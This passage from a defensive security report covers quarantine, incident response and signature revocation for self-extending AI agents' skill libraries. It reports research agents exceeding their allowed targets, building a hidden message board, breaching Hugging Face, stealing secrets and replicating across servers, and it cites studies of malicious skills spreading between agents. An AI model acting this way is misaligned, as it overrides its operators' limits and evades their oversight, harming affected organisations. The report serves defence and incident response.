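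An operator therefore shouldn't treat a low estimate of $\rho$ for a library as evidence of safety. The gate is still justified despite the spread model's poor fit, because $\rho$ is zero whenever $q$ is zero, and the theorem does not use that model.

### When the curator makes mistakes

Under the third assumption, every agent-written skill stays in quarantine, which defeats most of the purpose of self-extension. In practice, a curator would review the skills and promote the good ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the curator's error rate then replaces the theorem's guarantee, but don't analyse that case.

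The spread model gives a rough estimate of how many infected skills a curator must catch. If the curator wrongly approves a fraction $e$ of infected skills, each infected skill leads to about $e\rho$ new ones that agents can retrieve. An infection with $\rho = 1.44$ would die out if the curator caught more than 31% of infected skills. If the curator relied on Bandit's 85% detection rate, $e\rho$ would fall to 0.22. After the small rewrite that cut Bandit's rate to 7%, $e\rho$ would be 1.34, and the infection would keep growing.

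So even a fairly careless curator might stop the spread, though some harmful skills would get through. However, the calculation treats mistakes as independent, and copies of the same harmful code look alike, so a curator who approves one copy may well approve the next for the same reason. When a curator discovers a bad approval, it makes sense to recheck everything that resembles the approved code.

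The other difficulty is the curator's workload. If an agent wrote a skill on each of 153 tasks, as in the experiments, and each skill took ten minutes to review, the curator would need more than 25 hours. The search software could count how often it would have returned each quarantined skill, so the curator could review the useful ones first and delete those that no task needed.

### The order of work for a running agent

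A skill in quarantine is a file, and it can wait. A running agent may be doing damage, may have given its tools to other agents, and may hold credentials that work from anywhere. OpenAI's account of its response in July 2026 suggests five steps, roughly in this order:

1. Stop or isolate the agent. Stopping it ends its activity but loses whatever was in the computer's memory. Suspending it and cutting its network connection preserves that evidence and makes it easier to resume if the alarm was false.
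2. Cut off its credentials, because other agents may have copies. OpenAI's agents, for example, shared the Hugging Face credentials they found.
3. Preserve the evidence. Responders should copy the logs, files, messages and skill library before anyone cleans up, and store the copies where no agent can read them.
4. Find related runs. These include agents that use the same model, storage, credentials or skill library.
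5. Decide whether to restart, and under what restrictions.

The first two steps should happen almost together, because cutting an agent's network connection stops it from using its credentials but doesn't stop a second agent from using them. With a self-extending agent, the fourth step has to cover skills as well as runs. The safest choice is to return to quarantine every skill the agent has saved since its last trustworthy state, including any that a curator has approved.

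### OpenAI's response in June and July 2026

OpenAI had a chance to follow these steps three times. The table gives the main events, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the service that supplied their software packages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
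| 5 July | After the service crashed, responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet at 00:06 and began a new message board that afternoon |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised a new alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
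| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

On 27 June, the responders completed part of the fourth step. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. But they left the agents running, and the agents kept their administrator access for another week.

The decision probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does now, because suspicious network activity is normal in a hacking exercise. But the agents' assigned targets did not include OpenAI's own package service, and the responders knew the agents were using it in unintended ways. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

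The response on 5 July was much better. OpenAI completed the first three steps within hours of opening an incident, and by the next day it had rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new work and reported the flaw to the software's developer. It then restarted the evaluations without finishing the fourth step. The incident-response leaders did not realise that the message board existed or how important it was, although the responders on 27 June had already found it.

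As a result, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found but did not deal with agents that had learned to look for such flaws and share them. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, through a different weakness. A pause on 27 June might have failed in the same way. It would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to find out what the agents were doing together and had kept the evaluations closed until it knew.

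The third response, on 19 July, began with an alert and took more than five and a half hours to reach the running agents. Agents did much of that day's damage during those hours, when they read the 956 secrets, took full control of the machine underneath the package service and created a new administrator account.

OpenAI went much further once it understood the scale of the incident. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym completely and initially cut off all outgoing network access for research workloads of this kind. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the model most responsible, along with models derived from it. Finding every related run took more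 than a week, even with the whole company involved, and OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

### False alarms and lost work

An operator can't stop an agent at every alarm without losing a lot of work. Suppose a pause costs $W$, an uninterrupted incident would cost $H$, and the chance that the alarm is real is $p$. If the pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

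$$pH > W$$

For example, if a pause wastes \$2,000 of computing and staff time and a break-in would cost \$1 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than a 0.2% chance of being real, so an operator could accept hundreds of false alarms for each real one.

The calculation is less favourable in practice, because a pause may come too late and frequent interruptions cause other problems. Staff who see nothing but false alarms may start dismissing them, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some warnings about flawed training exercises. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm, for instance by leaving a database partly changed. Operators can reduce $W$ by having agents save their progress regularly and by planning safe places to stop, which may be easier than making the alarms more accurate.

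OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when one of its monitors of agents' reasoning detects something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The alert on 19 July came from a security tool, not from one of these monitors. If responders had applied the same rule to it, with 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision, they would have paused the agents by about 13:03, roughly 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

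OpenAI also says its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident. A page alone would also not have been enough. When a tool raised an alert on 27 June, the people who answered it let the run continue.

### Who can stop a run

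The person who receives an alarm at night should be able to pause an agent without asking anyone. If pausing needs a research manager's approval, the agent keeps working until the manager replies, and the manager may have a deadline that depends on the run. Restarting can usually wait until morning, and it should need agreement from people who understand both the security failure and the agent's behaviour. On 7 July, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, and knowing about it could have changed the decision to restart.

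Under OpenAI's plan, staff who are paged can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is writing down which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must take part, and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It is also building tools that can stop every evaluation of a particular type, and a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

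These are sensible changes, though several were still in development when OpenAI described them. Automatic shutdown is perhaps the most useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone being awake. It needs the same protection as the audit log, since an agent that can edit the shutdown software or block the page could keep itself running. An operator can test it by triggering an unannounced false alarm and measuring how long the agent takes to stop.

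### Reporting deadlines

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies that develop the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must notify a new state office within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk.

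California's SB 53 gives developers longer. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for AI have between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

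An agent that disables its log may not trigger these duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or very large losses. The fourth, which most closely matches sleeper-style evasion, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

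It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI and a regulator could easily disagree about whether the agents' behaviour had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. If it did qualify, and the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it in New York and until 4 August in California. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

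Both deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so if a company dismisses an early alert, the reporting period may not begin for weeks. New York's "reasonable belief" standard reduces this problem a little. The state can also fine a developer with annual revenue above \$500 million up to \$1 million for a first failure to report, and up to \$3 million for later ones.

New York doesn't require a developer to finish its investigation before reporting an incident. The first report needs only the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. The European reports need much more, including the chain of events and the root cause. A company that wiped the affected machines before copying their logs would struggle to provide either.

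## Revoking signatures, keys and credentials

Quarantine is easiest for code that nothing depends on yet. Once a curator has signed a skill and agents on many machines are loading it, the operator has to revoke the signature. This works only if every system that might run the skill receives the revocation and enforces it.

### What a signature shows

To sign a skill, a curator computes a hash of its files and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, the files have not changed since they were signed, and whoever signed them had the private key.

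*Threat Model*, the security notes of a small project that packages agent extensions, warns that the project's current keys show that a package is unmodified but not who signed it. In ordinary code signing, a company called a certificate authority checks who a developer is, then issues a certificate that links the developer's name to a key.

A signature does not show that code is safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files. About 1.9 million of them had certificates from public authorities, though most of those were unwanted programs such as adware, which are less harmful than malware. Some attackers had stolen a developer's key, and others had obtained certificates under the name of another company or an invented one.

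A curator's signature is therefore only as reliable as the review behind it. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that requiring every skill a registry serves to be signed keeps attackers out only if they cannot get a signature.

### Choosing what to revoke

An operator can revoke one skill, the key that signed it, or the credentials of an agent that used it:

| What to revoke | When | What stops | What remains to be done |
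|---|---|---|---|
| One skill's signature | The curator approved a bad skill, but the signing key is safe | Agents stop loading those exact files | Find altered copies |
| The signing key | Somebody else may have used the key | Agents stop loading everything signed with it, or everything signed after a chosen date | Re-sign the good skills with a new key |
| An agent's credentials | The agent has misbehaved, or its passwords and keys may have leaked | Other services refuse requests that use them | Deal with the skills the agent saved |

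Suppose the coding agent's test helper deletes log entries. If the curator reviewed the helper and missed the problem, revoking that one signature is enough to withdraw the approval. If the helper has a valid signature but the curator has no record of reviewing it, somebody else may have used the key, and every other signature made with it is in doubt. If the helper ran while the agent held credentials for publishing releases, the operator should also replace those credentials, because the helper may have copied them.

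Replacing credentials is urgent because services often check little else. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token without having authority for a particular request. A service that checks only the token will accept a harmful request if the token is valid.

Revoking a signing key is usually the most disruptive option, since it can disable hundreds of good skills at once. Certificate authorities can limit the disruption by choosing an effective date. A separate timestamping service records when each developer signed a file, and only signatures made after the effective date stop counting. If a thief signed harmful files at times $m_1, m_2, \ldots$, an effective date $r$ covers all of them only if

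$$r \le \min(m_1, m_2, \ldots)$$

For example, a thief might use the curator's key to sign one skill on 3 March and another on 20 March. An operator who knows only about the second might choose 20 March as the revocation's effective date, which would leave the skill signed on 3 March valid. When the date of the theft is uncertain, invalidating every signature the key ever made is safer. The curator can then re-sign the skills whose hashes match its own review records, without reviewing them again.

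### Four ways to withdraw approval

A revocation list contains the signatures or certificates that are no longer trusted. Each machine downloads the list at intervals and refuses anything on it. Until the next download, the machine still accepts anything the operator has revoked since the last one.

With an online check, the machine queries a server about a signature when it needs to use the signed code. The answer can be much more recent, but the machine needs a working connection. If the server doesn't reply, the machine must either refuse the code, which may stop legitimate work, or accept it, which engineers call soft-fail and which leaves revocation with no effect. As a compromise, an operator could let machines rely on a saved answer for, say, an hour, then refuse the code if the server is still unreachable.

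Short-lived credentials don't need a revocation list. An issuer outside the agent's control grants a credential that lasts perhaps five minutes, and checks that the agent is still approved before each renewal. The operator revokes the credential by telling the issuer to stop renewing it. An agent that ran for four and a half days would need about 1,300 renewals, and a fault in the issuer would stop every agent within five minutes.

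A timestamped signature on code can stay valid after its certificate expires, because developers don't want their programs to stop working then. An operator who wants old skill approvals to lapse therefore has to put an end date on the approvals themselves.

Approval can also lapse when the approved bytes change, as it does for build instructions in L3M. This protects against a skill that an agent edits after review, even if nobody notices the edit, but not against one that was already harmful when the curator signed it.

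### How revocation has worked for ordinary software

Revocation has been slow in ordinary code signing. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) found that certificate authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a compromised Windows certificate after malware signed with it appeared. Under industry rules at the time, authorities had to start investigating a report within 24 hours and normally had to revoke the certificate within seven days.

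Much of the delay probably came before anyone made a report. Kim and colleagues estimated that even a large antivirus company could see only about 36.5% of the compromised certificates in use. In the newer study, Zhao and colleagues found that an average of 51 days passed between an attacker signing a piece of malware and VirusTotal first detecting it, or 66 days when the attacker had used a stolen key.

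Apple's system has also had long delays in revoking certificates. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) examined 857 revoked certificates linked to malicious macOS software and found an average of 161 days between issue and revocation. One certificate, linked to a North Korean hacking group, lasted 721 days before it was revoked. These figures count from the day of issue, so they may include time before anyone misused the certificate and are not directly comparable with the Windows average.

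All these averages leave out certificates that nobody revoked. In the newer Windows study, public authorities had issued 11,797 certificates that were used to sign malware and had revoked only 2,072 of them (17.6%).

Revocation can also fail after an authority acts. Zhao and colleagues checked 1,354 revoked certificates with timestamped malicious files and found that 322 had effective dates set too late, which left 2,792 of the files valid. The 2018 study had found the same mistake with 62 certificates. It also found 788 certificates that gave no address for a revocation list or an online checking service, so a client had no way to learn of a revocation.

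Certificate authorities can no longer revoke some abused certificates. A revocation notice must be signed, and Windows normally expects the signature to come from the certificate that issued the abused one. If the issuing certificate has expired, the authority may have had to destroy the key needed to sign the notice. Zhao and colleagues call these abused certificates "ghost certificates" and identified 3,789 of them, 39% of the abused certificates that remained unrevoked. The operator of a skill library can avoid this problem by keeping the means to revoke signatures for as long as any agent accepts them.

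A company with a private skill library should be able to revoke signatures much faster than these studies suggest. In ordinary code signing, one company may discover the abuse, another revokes the certificate, and millions of separate machines have to receive the revocation. A company that runs its own library controls all of these steps, but a public registry doesn't, so its delays could be closer to those for ordinary software.

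Kim and colleagues describe code signing as "default-valid", meaning that software trusts a certificate until somebody shows that it is compromised. A private operator can also change this default. A curator could sign each skill for 90 days and renew only those still in use, so that forgotten skills would stop working.

### Actions taken before revocation takes effect

An agent can take many actions during even a short delay. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 logged actions in the July attack. These actions took four and a half days, according to 凤凰网科技's *揭秘AI入侵Hugging Face全过程* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's account. That is an average of about 163 actions an hour.

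At that rate, a machine that had just downloaded a daily revocation list could allow about 3,900 more actions before its next download. If the revocation came at a random time of day, the average would be about half that. A credential that expires after five minutes would allow at most about 14.

People also need time to decide to revoke. On 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the first alert to begin stopping its agents. Adding that response time changes the comparison:

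| Method | Longest delay after the decision | Actions during that delay | Actions including the response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute credential | 5 minutes | 14 | 920 |
| List refreshed hourly | 1 hour | 163 | 1,070 |
| List refreshed daily | 24 hours | 3,900 | 4,800 |

Refreshing the revocation list hourly instead of daily removes most of the avoidable delay. Switching from an hourly list to five-minute credentials prevents only about 150 more actions unless the operator also responds faster. An operator with a daily list should therefore shorten the refresh interval first, then work on response time.

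These numbers are only a rough guide. The rate covers the whole attack, which involved hundreds of agents, so a single agent would probably be slower. Activity also spiked on the third day, when the same delay would have allowed many more actions than average. The number of actions is a poor measure of harm, because many actions achieve nothing and a single one can be enough to copy a password.

### Revoking the original skill

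The EVOMAL experiments showed that revoking the skill that started a problem may achieve very little. Five rounds after the researchers removed the planted skills, Qwen3-Coder-Next was still adding malicious ones on 68% of tasks, about the same as the 66.7% it reached when the planted skills were left in place. By then, the model's own copies were enough to keep malicious skills spreading.

The copies lasted because they were useful for many tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 tended to write general-purpose helpers, and infected helpers kept appearing in about 65% of later searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose copies died out, wrote skills for narrower tasks. An operator cleaning up a library should therefore check the most frequently retrieved skills first.

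Deleting the records from which an agent learned a skill can also leave the skill in place. In the SkillJack study, Ying and colleagues gave an agent system the same 25 tasks under three conditions. When the system was given the harmful records directly, 17 tasks triggered the harmful behaviour. When it used skills distilled from those records, 10 did. After the researchers deleted the records but kept the skills, 8 did, which is 80% of the number before deletion.

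The exact percentage means little, because it depends on a difference of two tasks and the study used only one model. The study also counted a task as triggered if the system selected a skill that the detectors flagged as harmful, even if the skill did no damage. But the main result is unsurprising, because the skills were in a separate library.

### Finding the descendants

To revoke everything that came from a bad skill, an operator needs to know what the agent had read when it wrote each of its other skills. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a way to record this for agents' memories. Each entry includes who wrote it, a hash of the source material, how far to trust it, and links to the earlier entries it came from. The writer signs the entry, and the system adds it to an append-only log, so nobody can later remove a link without being noticed.

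The same kind of record would work for skills. Suppose a small library contains these five:

| Skill | Skills the agent had read when writing it |
|---|---|
| Test helper | None |
| Log summariser | None |
| Release checker | Test helper |
| Deployment script | Release checker and log summariser |
| Report writer | Log summariser |

If the test helper is bad, the operator looks for skills that list it as a parent and finds the release checker. The operator then looks for skills that list the release checker and finds the deployment script. No skill lists the deployment script as a parent, so the search ends. The log summariser and the report writer can stay in use.

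In general, if $D_k$ is the set of suspect skills after $k$ steps, the next set is

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : s \text{ has a parent in } D_k\}$$

and the search stops when a step adds nothing new. The operator can also follow the links backwards. If the release checker were the first skill to cause trouble, its parent would be an obvious place to look for the origin.

A descendant is not necessarily harmful. When agents in the EVOMAL experiments retrieved a planted skill, they copied its harmful code between 26% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. Revoking every descendant permanently would therefore discard many clean skills. It makes more sense to suspend them all at once, review them in quarantine, and restore the clean ones.

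This works only if the links are complete, and they often aren't. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that most systems record provenance as a static log for accountability, and few maintain links that software can follow to delete or undo something. Links are especially likely to disappear when an agent condenses many memories into a summary.

A clean-up that finds nearly every copy could still fail if agents can retrieve the rest and spread them again. Under the spread model from the EVOMAL study, two overlooked skills with a $\rho$ of 1.44 would become about 12 after five rounds, although that model's predictions were unreliable.

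Comparing skills directly may help where the records have gaps. *SkillTrace* (2026) looks for reuse in a skill's wording, its code and how it operates, including its steps and the tools it uses. A renamed copy with a rewritten description might still match on its code or its steps. Similarity cannot prove where a skill came from, so a match is better treated as a reason to review the skill.

The damage may also extend beyond the library. Chen and colleagues say a full rollback should cover the original memory and skills, as well as summaries, search indexes, permissions, saved plans, shared files and outputs sent elsewhere. They want any claim of recovery to state which items derived from the original memory and skills the operator has repaired and tested, which it cannot reach, and what remains uncertain. This standard is useful for auditors because an operator could otherwise report that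 it had revoked the malicious skill when much of the clean-up remained undone.

### Why revocation needs quarantine

Revocation depends on other systems refusing the revoked code or credential. If an agent has the signing key, it can sign a replacement as soon as the operator revokes the original. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents obtained a private key for making login tokens, according to 凤凰网科技. They could in theory have made new tokens as fast as the company revoked the old ones. To prevent this, the company would have had to replace the key and stop accepting tokens made with the old one.

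The software that checks for revocation may also be faulty. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems that store agents' memories. They gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. In one scenario, only the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy had been revoked. Others recorded the revocation but did not report it to the application, or reported it but still returned the old policy. Two systems returned both the revoked policy and the current one, ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario, and led agents to take the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents saw only the text of the policies, with nothing to show which was current.

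These policies were in a memory store, but a library of signed skills could fail in the same way if its search software ignored revocation marks. Checking where a record came from would not help, because the organisation itself had written the old policy. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each record when the agent reads it and withholds any it identifies as revoked or in conflict with a newer one. Quarantine is simpler. If the operator moves a revoked skill out of the searchable library, the search software can't return it, even if it ignores the mark.

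Copies on other machines are harder to reach. An offline machine cannot download a new revocation list, and a running program may never check one. The agents in the Hugging Face attack put copies of their software on 11 servers, and when one copy stopped, the others could restore it, so responders to an attack like this need to isolate all the affected machines at about the same time.

### What agent platforms support

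The Agent Skills format has spread faster than ways to withdraw a skill. Li and colleagues report that several dozen agent products have adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, and that community marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of packages. Under the format, a skill needs approval only once, which is close to the default-valid approach that has worked badly for ordinary software.

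The format also makes skills harder to recall than ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. Plugins ran on their providers' servers, so a provider could switch one off for everybody. A skill's files may be on each user's machine, and deleting its marketplace listing does not remove those copies.

The project described in *Threat Model* checks signatures against trusted keys and refuses to install a package that fails its policy. Its documentation lists revocation, quarantine, proof of the signer's identity and run-time enforcement of permissions as planned. The project is small and its documentation is undated, so it shows only that a tool can support signing before it supports revocation.

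A buyer who reads that a platform supports signed skills should therefore also ask how it revokes them. The operator can test revocation by signing a harmless skill, installing it on several machines, disconnecting one of them and then revoking the skill. The operator can then time how long each connected machine keeps running the skill, and check whether the disconnected machine still accepts it before and after reconnecting. The slowest machine's time is a realistic estimate of how long an agent could keep acting before revocation takes effect.
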